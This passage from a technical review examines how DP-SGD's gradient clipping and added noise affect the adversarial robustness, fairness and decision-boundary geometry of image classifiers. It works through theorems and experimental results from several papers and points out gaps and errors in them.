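$$\mathrm{err}_\gamma(b)=\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-d(\theta-\gamma)}{\sqrt d\,s}\right)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b+d(\theta-\gamma)}{K\sqrt d\,s}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The first term counts errors on the negative class and the second counts errors on the positive class. Setting the derivative to zero gives the intercept with the lowest robust error. If we write a for d(θ − γ), it is

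$$b_\gamma=\frac{(K^2+1)\,a-2K\sqrt{a^2+\tfrac12(K^2-1)\,d\,s^2\ln K}}{K^2-1} .$$

With γ = 0, the formula gives $b_0$, the intercept with the lowest clean error. As γ grows, $b_\gamma$ falls. The attack shifts both classes by the same distance, but that distance spans more standard deviations in the negative class, which is more tightly packed. The best boundary under attack is therefore farther from the negative class than the best boundary on clean data.

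Only b is learned, so each example's gradient is a single number. Positive examples push b up and negative examples push it down, with varying strength in ordinary training. Bu and Zhang argue that the positive class pushes harder in total at $b_\gamma$, so ordinary training moves b back towards $b_0$. If C is small enough to clip every gradient, all examples push equally hard, so the two classes cancel out and b can stay at $b_\gamma$.

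They prove two theorems about an intercept $b_{\mathrm{DP}}$ learned with private training:

- **Theorem 2.** If $b_{\mathrm{DP}}<b_0$, there is some attack radius γ* > 0 at which no linear classifier has a lower robust error than the private one.
- **Theorem 3.** Fix a radius γ and suppose that $\frac{K^2+1}{2K}\gamma<|\theta-\gamma|+|\theta|$. If $b_\gamma<b_{\mathrm{DP}}<b_0$, the private classifier has a lower robust error than the one with the lowest clean error. Any intercept with a lower clean error than $b_{\mathrm{DP}}$ has a higher robust error.

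The last part of Theorem 3 means that the private classifier is Pareto optimal, in that changing the intercept can't improve both clean and robust accuracy. The theorems also hold for L2 attacks if γ is replaced with γ/√d.

### A worked example

Let K = 4, s = 0.2, θ = 1, d = 2 and γ = 0.075. The condition in Theorem 3 holds easily, since the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 1.925. The formula gives $b_0\approx1.09$ and $b_\gamma\approx1.00$, with these error rates:

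| Error rate | Intercept 1.09 (best without attack) | Intercept 1.00 (best under attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, both classes | 0.190% | 0.212% |
| Under attack, both classes | 0.420% | 0.360% |
| Under attack, negative class (tight) | 0.377% | 0.128% |
| Under attack, positive class (spread out) | 0.463% | 0.593% |

If clipping moved the intercept all the way from 1.09 to 1.00, it would prevent about six errors per 10,000 inputs under attack and cause about two more per 10,000 without an attack. The gain is small at this radius but grows with stronger attacks. At γ = 0.3, the same change in the intercept lowers the robust error from 7.7% to 4.7%.

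The improvement in average robustness at γ = 0.075 comes entirely from the negative class. The positive class, which was already harder to classify, becomes easier to attack.

Bu and Zhang also trained this classifier with DP-SGD on 10,000 examples, with a loose privacy budget of ε = 15. The learned intercepts were close to $b_\gamma$ for γ = 0.075. Removing the noise but keeping the clipping barely changed the average intercept, so in this simple problem the effect seems to come from clipping.

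### Weaknesses of the argument

The theorems show which intercepts are robust, but they don't show that clipping leads to them. Theorem 2 applies to any intercept below $b_0$, including one chosen without looking at the data. The radius γ* may also be too large to matter. In the worked example, an intercept of −0.49 is optimal at γ* = 1. An attack of that size moves the centres of both classes to the same point, and even the best linear classifier then misclassifies about 35% of inputs.

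The equal-pushes argument that clipping leads to $b_\gamma$ has a gap. If every gradient is clipped and the classes are the same size, the pushes cancel at *every* intercept, including $b_0$, so nothing draws $b$ towards $b_\gamma$ in particular. The final intercept must depend on other things, such as the starting point and the examples whose gradients are too short to be clipped.

The argument also depends on the loss, which Bu and Zhang don't specify. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the average push in the worked example at b = 1.00 is about 0.27 from the negative class and 0.08 from the positive class. Ordinary training would therefore lower the intercept further instead of returning it to $b_0$.

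This happens because a correct prediction still produces a gradient under this loss, and the negative class lies closer to the boundary. If the fixed weights were 20 instead of 1, with the boundary in the same place, only misclassified inputs and those very near the boundary would produce a large gradient. The positive class would then push about ten times as hard as the negative class, as Bu and Zhang's argument requires. So whether ordinary training pulls the intercept back depends on the loss and the size of the weights.

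Even if the argument is right for this problem, it may not carry over to neural networks:

- **Fixed weights.** Training a network changes which features it uses and how sensitive its scores are to each pixel. The model holds both constant and only moves the boundary back and forth.
- **A special distribution.** The result relies on two normal distributions with different spreads. If the spreads were equal, the best intercept would be zero at every radius below θ, and moving it could not improve robustness.
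- **No noise.** Bu and Zhang set the noise aside because its average is zero. With one learned parameter, the noise is a single number. With 100,000 parameters, the noise vector is about 316 times as long, while the limit on each clipped gradient is still C.

Bu and Zhang point out that some of the best private image classifiers train only a final linear layer on top of a pre-trained network, which they consider the same setting as their theorems. These classifiers are closer to that setting than a network trained from scratch, but they still differ from it because training adjusts all the weights of the final layer, and the attacker changes pixels, which pass through the pre-trained network before reaching that layer. A later section covers their experiments with such networks.

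*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* offers a different theory, in which clipping can either help or hurt robustness. If the noise is held fixed, lowering the clipping threshold C shrinks the part of the paper's upper bound on adversarial loss that comes from the attacker's changes, but increases the part that comes from poor learning. Because this is only a bound, it doesn't show which effect is larger in practice.

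### Rare and hard examples

Clipping gives examples more equal influence, which helps in Bu and Zhang's model because the two classes are the same size. With unequal classes, equal influence can leave the smaller class worse off.

Suppose a batch contains 900 examples of a common class and 100 of a rare one, and the two classes push a weight in opposite directions. The network already handles the common class well, so each common example has a gradient of size 0.1. It often gets the rare class wrong, so each rare example has a gradient of size 0.9. Without clipping, each class's gradients add up to a total size of 90, because the rare class's larger gradients make up for its smaller number of examples. Clipping at C = 0.1 leaves the common class's total at 90 but reduces the rare class's total to 10.

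Hard examples from a common class can lose influence in the same way. In ordinary training, a badly written digit that the network keeps misclassifying has a large gradient. Clipping shortens that gradient, perhaps to the length of the gradient for a slightly unclear digit.

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) reports that, in several image and language tasks, DP-SGD tends to reduce accuracy most for underrepresented and complex classes and subgroups. If the non-private network was already less accurate for some groups, DP-SGD widened the gap. According to Tursynbek and colleagues, a private network in one of the experiments classified faces by gender much less accurately for Black people than for white people.

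*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) measured the effect on an unbalanced version of MNIST in which the digit 8 was rare. At ε = 6.55, private training lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points on the well-represented digits and by 68 points on the 8s. The network also learned the 8s more slowly than with non-private SGD.

Neither group size nor initial accuracy explains every case, though. In another experiment from the same study, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for men than for women, even though men were not the smaller group and the non-private model was more accurate for them.

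These experiments compare SGD with full DP-SGD, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from clipping and how much from noise. The two probably make each other worse, because clipping weakens the signal from a rare class and the noise can then more easily drown out what remains.

Xu and Chen include both effects in their theory of two-layer networks. They define a clipping factor for each group, which is C divided by an estimate of how long the group's gradients can be. A smaller factor means heavier clipping and raises the bound on the group's test loss. The bound is also higher for groups with a smaller share of the training data. But a group with long gradients won't necessarily do worse overall, because its gradients may be long due to strong features, which are easier to learn despite the noise.

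Xu and Chen cite three papers from 2025 that try to make clipping fairer by changing the clipping rule. One clips smoothly, and another adapts the clipping norm within set bounds. Xu and Chen also cite a 2023 study by Berrada and colleagues, in which private networks pre-trained on large datasets and fine-tuned with large batches had only marginal differences between groups. The harm to rare groups may therefore depend heavily on how the network is trained.

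### Robustness by class

The studies above don't show that clipping makes rare classes less robust, because a class can lose accuracy without becoming easier to attack. Clipping could well have that effect, though, since a network that has learned little about a class probably classifies many of its examples by a narrow margin, and a small change to those examples could cause errors.

Xu and Chen measured robustness for individual classes and groups, though only on a small scale. In their MNIST experiment, the private network was both less accurate and less robust on a digit when it had fewer training images of that digit. Under attack, it retained all of its clean accuracy on the digit with 1,000 images, 89% with 500 and 85% with 100.

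They also attacked a private network on artificial data with two classes, each made up of a common and a rare group. As they increased the noise, adversarial loss rose for some groups and classes.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of clipping. The artificial-data test varied the noise. The MNIST test used both clipping and noise, with C fixed at 0.1, and had no non-private network for comparison. Training networks with SGD, with clipping alone and with full DP-SGD, then attacking each digit separately, would show how much of the rare digit's fragility is due to clipping.

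## What does the added noise do to robustness?

In most experiments that raise the noise, networks become easier to fool, and far easier at high noise levels. This is probably because noise leaves a random component in the weights, so the network responds to changes in the input that are unrelated to its class. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* gives a mathematical version of this explanation, but its main theorem doesn't prove that noise harms robustness.

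### How noise accumulates in the weights

At each step, the noise in DP-SGD moves each weight by a random amount with standard deviation ησC/B, where η is the learning rate and B the batch size. These random moves partly cancel over time, so after T steps their total has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma\,C\sqrt{T}}{B}.$$

Boenisch and colleagues used η = 0.05, B = 250 and 50 epochs, which makes T = 12,000 steps. The formula gives about 0.03 per weight at σ = 1.3 and C = 1, and about 0.66 at σ = 3 and C = 10.

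A common initialisation, and the default in the TensorFlow software they used, gives a layer's weights a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n_{\mathrm{in}}+n_{\mathrm{out}})}$, where $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{out}}$ are the numbers of incoming and outgoing connections per unit. This is between 0.04 and 0.06 for the first three layers of their custom network, but only 0.016 for the largest layer of their LeNet, which has 7,744 inputs and 120 outputs. Noise of 0.03 is therefore smaller than the custom network's initial weights but almost twice as large as most of LeNet's. Noise of 0.66 is more than ten times as large as either.

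The random-walk formula ignores the pull of the loss, which moves a weight back when noise has made predictions worse. Suppose the loss has curvature λ along one weight, so that moving the weight a distance z from its best value creates a gradient of λz. If ηλ is small and clipping doesn't weaken the pull, the random walk levels off at a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\sigma C}{B}\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}} .$$

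With σ = 1.3, C = 1 and λ = 0.01, that is 0.008 instead of 0.03. But when a weight barely affects the training loss, the loss has almost no curvature to pull it back, so the noise in it keeps growing. The formula is most accurate for these weights, and an attacker may be able to exploit them, because training did little to correct their response to unusual inputs.

### Why random weights matter

For a linear unit with score w·x, an attacker who changes the input by at most γ in L2 norm can change the score by up to $\gamma\|w\|_2$, so an attack of the same size can shift the score more when the weight vector is longer.

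A larger weight norm does not by itself make a classifier less robust. If every weight becomes ten times larger, an attack moves the score ten times as far, but the score also starts ten times as far from zero, so the distance to the decision boundary, $|w\cdot x|/\|w\|_2$, stays the same.

Random weights make a unit's weight vector longer without adding much useful score. Suppose the weight vector is w = u + r, where u has length 1 and points along the feature that separates the classes, and r is random with standard deviation s in each of n coordinates. The length of w is then about $\sqrt{1+ns^2}$. For an image that consists only of the feature, x = vu, the score is v(1 + r·u), and r·u has a standard deviation of just s. All n random weights make the unit more sensitive, but only their component along u affects this image's score.

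With 784 pixels and s = 0.03, the length of w grows from 1 to about 1.3. The unit still classifies the image correctly almost every time, but the typical distance to the boundary falls by 23%. With s = 0.66, the length is about 18.5. The unit is still correct about 93% of the time, but the typical distance falls to about 5% of its original value. Noise can therefore leave a classifier fairly accurate but very easy to fool. Accuracy on real images would probably fall further, because they contain much besides the useful feature and random weights respond to that too.

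### What happens when researchers raise the noise

The random-walk formula depends on σ and C only through their product, so it predicts that networks with a similar σC will be about equally vulnerable, even if their privacy guarantees differ. Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs fixed, so their results can test this. In the table below, "BA" is the Boundary Attack's success rate at an L2 radius of 1, and the second column comes from the formula.

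| Training | Noise per weight | LeNet CW distance | LeNet BA | Custom CW distance | Custom BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0, C = 1 | 0 | 1.11 | 38.0% | 1.41 | 19.5% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 38.5% | 1.37 | 21.6% |
| σ = 2, C = 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 36.3% | 1.31 | 22.6% |
| σ = 3, C = 1 | 0.07 | 1.01 | 40.9% | 1.24 | 26.0% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 0.09 | 1.03 | 41.3% | 1.17 | 26.6% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 49.7% | 0.80 | 51.3% |
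| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 57.2% | 0.45 | 86.9% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 65.2% | 0.29 | 98.3% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 91.5% | 0.50 | 93.6% |

Vulnerability rises with the estimated noise in both architectures, with few exceptions. The networks with σ = 3, C = 1 and σ = 1.3, C = 3 also fit the prediction, since they have similar estimated noise and similar results on every measure, even though the network with σ = 3 has a much stricter privacy guarantee.

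Clipping also varies in this table, but the results for networks trained with clipping alone show that it can't explain the trend. Masked gradients may distort the CW distances at high σ and C, but not the Boundary Attack results.

At C = 1, where the noise is lowest, it has a modest effect. As σ went from 0 to 3, the success rate on LeNet rose from 38.0% to 40.9%, which could be due to chance. On the custom network, it rose from 19.5% to 26.0%, an increase of more than three standard errors, though each setting had only one training run.

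The formula also doesn't explain why the noise harmed the custom network so much more than LeNet at σ = 1.3 and C = 10. LeNet's largest layer started with smaller weights, so the same noise was larger relative to them. LeNet may have been less affected because the loss constrained its weights more tightly, or because its average pooling smooths out changes to individual pixels, whereas the custom network uses max pooling. Nobody has tested either explanation on these networks.

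Tursynbek and colleagues also varied σ on MNIST and found that accuracy under FGSM fell faster in noisier networks. Their results on corrupted digits, all with C = 1, show the same trend:

| σ | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on corrupted digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 97.22% | 77.42% |
| 1.3 | 96.53% | 74.73% |
| 1.5 | 96.34% | 73.52% |

When the noise level σ rose from 0.7 to 1.5, clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points and accuracy on corrupted digits fell by 3.9. The non-private network scored 90.72% on the corrupted digits, and most of the gap between it and the private network at σ = 1.5 was already present at σ = 0.7. Clipping may account for some of this gap, but the comparison can't show how much because it has no network trained with clipping alone.

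Tursynbek and colleagues conclude that privacy and robustness do not conflict when gradient noise is large. Their evidence is the FGSM plateau, which gradient masking probably explains.

### A theory of noise in two-layer networks

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen study artificial inputs made of two patches, each a list of $d$ numbers. One patch contains a feature that identifies the class, and the other is Gaussian noise, independent of the class, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, and all four features are perpendicular to each other.

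The network has m neurons for each of the two classes. Each neuron applies its weights to both patches and passes the results through a ReLU, and the score for class k is

$$F_k(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\max\big(0,\;w_{k,r}\cdot x^{(j)}\big).$$

Training changes the weights $w_{k,r}$ but not the factor 1/m. The noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation $\sigma_n$, which equals σC/B in the notation used here. For a feature u, the feature-to-noise ratio is

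$$\mathcal F=\frac{\|u\|_2}{\sigma_n}.$$

With $\sigma_n$ = 0.1, a feature of length 4 has a ratio of 40, and one of length 0.5 has a ratio of 5. Xu and Chen first derive an upper bound $\bar L$ on the clean test loss. One of its terms is inversely proportional to $\mathcal F$, so it doubles when the noise doubles. The other terms shrink with more training steps or more training data.

Their Theorem 3.7 then adds the effect of an attack of radius γ in the Lp norm:

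$$L^{\mathrm{adv}}\le\bar L+O\big(\gamma\,d^{1-1/p}\,V\big),\qquad V=\sqrt d\,\sigma_0+\frac{TC+\sigma_n\sqrt{Td}}{m},$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a change in its input. An attack can therefore change a neuron's output by no more than the length of the neuron's weight vector times the length of the change. The factor V limits the length of the weights and has three parts:

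- **The gradient term, TC/m,** allows for the clipped gradients. Their average is never longer than C, and the bound assumes that all T steps could point in the same direction.
- **The noise term, √(Td)σₙ/m,** is the random walk. The factor √T comes from adding up T random moves, and √d from the d weights in each neuron.
- **The initial-weight term, √dσ₀,** is the typical length of a neuron's weight vector before training, when each weight has standard deviation σ₀.

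The factor $d^{1-1/p}$ converts the attack radius into a limit on the L2 length of the change. For both L2 and L∞ attacks, this factor is √d times as large as necessary, which loosens the bound.

The printed theorem also omits the learning rate η, which multiplies both the gradient term and the noise term in the proof. With η restored, the noise term is the random-walk formula multiplied by √d/m. The 1/m is doubtful because DP-SGD adds full-strength noise to every neuron's weights, and the average length of those weight vectors doesn't shrink as the number of neurons grows.

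Xu and Chen interpret the theorem in two ways. First, noise makes the network learn patterns unrelated to the class, which a robust network would remove. Second, noise makes the weights longer, so an attack changes the neurons' outputs more. The linear unit above suggests that these explanations should be combined, because longer weights do no harm if the useful scores grow in proportion, but they do when the extra length points in irrelevant directions.

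Boenisch and colleagues suggest that the large gradients in private networks could explain their vulnerability, because earlier work linked larger gradients to more effective attacks. But scaling up all the logits also enlarges their gradients, without moving any decision boundary.

### Longer training at the same privacy budget

The noise term grows with √T if σ stays fixed, but longer training then uses more of the privacy budget. To keep ε fixed, the noise variance must grow in proportion to T, so $\sigma_n$ grows with √T and the noise term grows with √T · √T = T. Quadrupling the number of steps then doubles the noise per step and quadruples the accumulated noise.

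The approximation $\varepsilon\propto q\sqrt T/\sigma$, with q = B/n for n training examples, gives the same result for the random walk:

$$\frac{\eta\sigma C\sqrt T}{B}\;\propto\;\frac{\eta\,C\,T}{n\,\varepsilon}.$$

At a fixed ε and number of steps, the estimated accumulated noise does not depend on batch size. A larger batch reduces the noise in the averaged gradient, but it also uses each example more often and so requires a larger σ. More training data or a larger ε reduces the accumulated noise. This estimate ignores the effect of the loss gradient on the weights.

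### Limits of the theorem

Theorem 3.7 gives an upper bound on the loss, so the bound could grow while the loss stays the same. Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound, but only for the expected clean loss. An attacker can always leave an input unchanged, so adversarial loss is never below clean loss. Noise that makes a network inaccurate enough must therefore also raise its adversarial loss, but this doesn't show that the network's correct predictions become more fragile.

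The noise term is also a small part of the bound. Dividing it by the gradient term gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}\,\sigma_n}{TC}=\frac{\sigma}{B}\sqrt{\frac dT}.$$

With σ = 3, B = 250, T = 12,000 and d = 784, the ratio of the noise term to the gradient term is about 0.3%. Removing the doubtful factor 1/m from the noise term would raise this ratio to at most about 10% for a network with 32 neurons per class. The gradient term assumes that every step is as long as clipping permits and that all steps point in the same direction, so it probably overstates how far the gradients move the weights. The noise's real share could be much larger, but the theorem doesn't show this.

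The theorem also does not show that DP-SGD is worse than SGD. Applying the same proof to SGD would remove the noise term and replace C with the maximum length of an unclipped gradient. If clipping shortens gradients substantially, the attack part of the bound would be larger for SGD, which is the opposite of what Xu and Chen conclude about private training.

Some of the assumptions are also strong. The proof requires the loss on every test example to stay above some fixed positive number, but the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero when a network is very confident and correct. The theorem would therefore not cover private networks with saturated probabilities, which may be the ones with masked gradients. Xu and Chen consider the assumption mild because a randomly perturbed network is unlikely to reach a loss of exactly zero, but a positive loss can still be too small to satisfy it.

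The proof also requires features to be much longer than $\sigma_p$, and $\sigma_n$ to be no larger than $\sigma_p$. Real images don't divide neatly into a patch with a perpendicular feature and a patch of pure noise, and most networks train more than one layer.

### Xu and Chen's experiments

Xu and Chen tested the theory on 450 artificial training examples and 450 test examples, with patches of 100 numbers and $\sigma_p$ = 0.2. The common and rare features had lengths of 4 and 2 in one class and 1.5 and 0.5 in the other. They trained a network with 64 neurons for 20 epochs at several noise levels and attacked it using PGD with a radius of 0.02.

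Adversarial loss rose with the noise for some groups, but clean loss generally rose too. The theory's claim about robustness requires the difference between the two losses to grow, and Xu and Chen don't report that difference. The attack was also much stronger relative to some features than others. If the radius is in the L∞ norm, an attacker can change a patch by up to 0.2 in the L2 norm, which is 5% of the longest feature's length and 40% of the shortest one's.

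In their padding experiment, Xu and Chen treat the object as the feature and the background as noise, so shrinking the object within a larger background should lower the feature-to-noise ratio. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Padding ratio | LeNet, MNIST | Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% / 95% | 58% / 3% | 93% / 78% |
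| 26% | 97% / 89% | 54% / 2% | 93% / 77% |
| 50% | 95% / 50% | 51% / 1% | 93% / 66% |
| 62% | 94% / 20% | 48% / 0% | not reported |
| 75% | 86% / 1% | 46% / 0% | 91% / 20% |

The CIFAR-10 network was already so fragile without padding that its robust accuracy could hardly fall further. Robustness collapsed on MNIST, but padding changes the images, not the privacy noise. It also makes the attack stronger relative to the digit. Halving a digit's width and height quarters its area, so its L2 length roughly halves, while the attacker can still change all 784 pixels by the same amount, including the new background. A network trained without privacy might therefore lose robustness too, but Xu and Chen did not test one. Attacking a non-private LeNet on the same padded digits would show how much of the collapse is due to DP-SGD.

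The gap between clean and robust accuracy does fit another of their findings. In a simulation with two equally common classes, clean accuracy dropped suddenly once the noise passed a certain level, rather than declining smoothly. A prediction stays correct as long as the right class scores higher than the wrong one, so noise can shrink that lead considerably without causing errors. An attack also reduces the lead, so robust accuracy should collapse at a lower noise level than clean accuracy.

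Xu and Chen also tried to limit the damage by freezing the 77% of weights with the smallest magnitude early in training. On MNIST at ε = 1, this raised LeNet's clean accuracy from 95.11% to 96.71%. Frozen weights stop accumulating noise, and if only 23% of the weights keep changing, the noise vector added at each step is about half as long. If accumulated noise makes networks fragile, freezing should also improve robustness, but they did not test this by attacking the frozen networks.

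### Noise in high dimensions

Theories disagree about whether noise does more harm when inputs have many dimensions. Hayes and Balle (2022), in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, analyse how fast training converges when it is both private and adversarial. Privacy adds terms proportional to dσ² to their convergence bound, where d is the number of input dimensions, and adversarial training adds a dependence on the attack radius. These additions are almost independent, and the only term that combines them is negative. Private noise makes robust learning harder as d grows, but mostly by adding its own difficulty to that of adversarial training. Their result applies to networks trained to resist attacks and does not cover how fragile a private network is when trained on ordinary images.

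By contrast, *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where noise improves clean accuracy. The inputs also have a signal patch and a noise patch, and the network has two layers with a smoothed ReLU. Each training step uses the whole dataset and adds Gaussian noise to the gradient without clipping it.

They compare the length of the signal μ with the typical length of the noise patch:

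$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}.$$

When this ratio is low enough, ordinary gradient descent can reduce the training loss almost to zero by memorising the noise patches of the training examples. It learns little about the signal, and its test error stays above 11% after enough training. Shi and colleagues prove that, in part of this range, noisy gradient descent with early stopping can generalise well. They suggest that the added noise may act as regularisation, which discourages the network from fitting irrelevant details.

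Ignoring constants and logarithms, the noise patch must fall in a narrow range, between $n^{1/q}$ and $\sqrt n$ times as long as the signal, where n is the number of training examples and q ≥ 3 describes the shape of the smoothed ReLU. For n = 1,000 and q = 3, the range is 10 to 32 times. In Xu and Chen's artificial data, the noise patch is at most four times as long as a feature, so the two theories cover different situations. Xu and Chen describe the results as complementary, since noise can help in high dimensions and can harm fairness and robustness in moderate ones.

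Shi and colleagues prove results about accuracy rather than robustness, but their account of memorisation matters for both. A network that memorises noise patches when trained without added noise also has weights pointing in directions irrelevant to the class. If the noise added for privacy prevents some of that memorisation, it could remove some irrelevant directions while adding others. Attacking networks trained with and without the added noise on this task would show which effect is larger.

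## Are the decision boundaries of private networks closer to the data and more curved?

The decision boundary seems to lie somewhat closer to the data in networks trained with DP-SGD. In 2020, Tursynbek and colleagues estimated that the average distance was about 15% shorter on MNIST and 11% shorter on CIFAR-10. The evidence that the boundary is more curved is weaker, because their measure of curvature also depends on the size of the network's logits.

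### Estimates, upper bounds and lower bounds

The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary divides the gap between two logits by how fast that gap can close. For L2 distance, this rate is the L2 length of the difference between the two logits' gradients. For L∞ distance, it is the L1 norm of that difference, which is the sum of its absolute values, so the estimate for an image x of class y is

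$$d_\infty=\min_{k\ne y}\frac{|f_y(x)-f_k(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x)-\nabla_x f_k(x)\|_1}.$$

If the logit gap is 2 and the two gradients differ by (3, 4), the L2 distance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the L∞ distance is 2/7, or about 0.29.

The DeepFool attack (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats this calculation, moving the image to the estimated boundary each time, until the predicted class changes. It also lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool may not find the smallest possible change. On a LeNet for MNIST, its changes averaged 20% of the image's length, while FGSM needed changes about as long as the image itself.

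The full DeepFool attack, like CW and the Boundary Attack, gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, but a single application of the formula can overestimate or underestimate that distance.

A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. With randomised smoothing, that boundary is the smoothed classifier's, not the underlying network's. If the network's boundary is a single flat surface, the smoothed classifier has the same boundary, and the certified radius equals the distance to it. Otherwise, the two boundaries can differ considerably.

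### Distances on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tursynbek and colleagues applied the linear formula once to every test image and reported these averages:

| Dataset | Norm, as printed | SGD | DP-SGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.154 | 0.131 | −15% |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.965 | 1.654 | −16% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.268 | 0.238 | −11% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.178 | 0.158 | −11% |

The scale of the logits cannot explain these differences, because it cancels out in the formula.

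The MNIST estimates also fit the PGD results for the same training settings. The average L∞ distance to the boundary equals the area under a plot of robust accuracy against attack radius, if misclassified images count as having a distance of zero. Joining the 40-step PGD accuracies at radii 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with straight lines gives an average distance of about 0.14 for SGD and 0.11 for DP-SGD. This is a rough calculation from four points, but the difference is in the same direction as in the MNIST estimates and similar in size.

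The linear estimates probably understate the gap. The formula takes the absolute value of the logit difference, so it gives a misclassified image a positive distance even though an attacker would not need to change it. On CIFAR-10, the non-private network misclassifies about 19% of images and the private one about 30%.

Private training does not always shorten the distance to the decision boundary, however. At the same noise multiplier and clipping norm as the MNIST network here, Boenisch and colleagues found that private training shortened CW distances on LeNet but lengthened them on their custom network.

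Linear estimates also fail when gradients are masked. A gradient of zero makes the estimated distance infinite, and a very steep gradient confined to a tiny region can make it far too short. Masking probably didn't affect the MNIST estimates much, since Boenisch and colleagues saw no PGD plateau at σ = 1.3 and C = 1. Tursynbek and colleagues report no such check for their CIFAR-10 network, which they trained with σ = 1 and C = 3.

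### An error in the CIFAR-10 figures

The average L2 and L∞ distances to the boundary printed for CIFAR-10 cannot both be correct. The L∞ distances are about 1.5 times the L2 distances, but the L∞ distance can never exceed the L2 distance. This also holds for distances computed with the formula, because it divides by the L1 norm to get the L∞ distance, and the L1 norm is at least as large as the L2 norm.

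Swapped labels would be a simple explanation for the CIFAR-10 distances, but the corrected figures would still be odd. The L2 distance would be only 1.5 times the L∞ distance, compared with about 13 times on MNIST. For the ratio to be that low, nearly all of the gradient would have to fall on a few of an image's 3,072 pixel values. One set of figures may therefore have the wrong scale, perhaps as well as the wrong label. A constant scale error would not affect the 11% differences.

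### Why curvature could matter

Curvature describes how quickly a slope changes. The curvature of the loss around an image comes from its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

For an MNIST image, H has 784 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature along one of 784 perpendicular directions. An eigenvalue of zero means the slope of the loss is constant in that direction. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss rises faster and faster as the image moves in that direction.

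Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived a link between curvature and distance for two-class problems. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, ν its largest eigenvalue, and c the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes. If a quadratic function describes the loss well around x, the smallest L2 change r* that fools the network satisfies

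$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

This bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With a gradient of length 1 and c = 1, the distance falls from 0.73 at ν = 1 to 0.13 at ν = 100.

Experiments suggest that lower curvature can make networks more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on curvature. The penalty raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at an L∞ radius of 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, but lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training reached 43.7% robust accuracy, with slightly lower clean accuracy than the curvature penalty.

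### Curvature in private networks

Tursynbek and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues at 100 random test images. On MNIST, the largest eigenvalue was about 100 times as high for the private network as for the non-private one, and the other large eigenvalues were higher too. On CIFAR-10, the private network's largest eigenvalue was also higher, but some of the next nine were not. The researchers concluded that DP-SGD makes decision boundaries more curved and networks therefore less robust.

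Larger logits could produce the same result without any change to the boundary. Consider a two-class network whose logit gap is a linear function w·x + b, so that its decision boundary is perfectly flat. The largest eigenvalue of its cross-entropy loss is

$$\nu=p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2,$$

where p is the probability of the correct class. Multiplying the logits by ten makes w ten times as long. For an image on the boundary, p stays at 0.5 and ν becomes 100 times as large. The boundary is as flat as before and in the same place.

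The same rescaling can lower the curvature at other images. If the logit gap in favour of the correct class grows from 1 to 10, p(1 − p) shrinks so much that ν falls by a factor of about 43. An average over 100 images could therefore depend mostly on a few images near the boundary. If 99 images had an eigenvalue of 1 and one had an eigenvalue of 10,000, the average would be about 101.

Tursynbek and colleagues do not report how large their networks' logits are, so the size of this effect is unknown. The effect is plausible, though, because Papernot and colleagues found that DP-SGD roughly tripled the size of first-layer activations in a similar network.

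The bound on distance does not remove the problem, because it implies a shorter distance at higher curvature only if g and c stay the same. Rescaling the logits changes both along with ν.

The method of calculating eigenvalues also matters, because a network built from ReLUs and max pooling has logits that are linear within small regions of input space. Its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles, and the exact second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere. An exact Hessian of the loss would therefore capture only the curvature of the softmax and cross-entropy, not the bends in the boundary.

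Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this by comparing gradients at two points a chosen distance apart, which can capture the bends between them. Tursynbek and colleagues say they follow this work but do not state the distance they used.

Measuring the boundary directly would be a better test. A researcher could find a point on the boundary, take small steps along it in several directions, and record how quickly the boundary's orientation changes. The orientation depends only on the direction of the gradient of the logit gap, so multiplying the logits by a positive constant would not affect the result.

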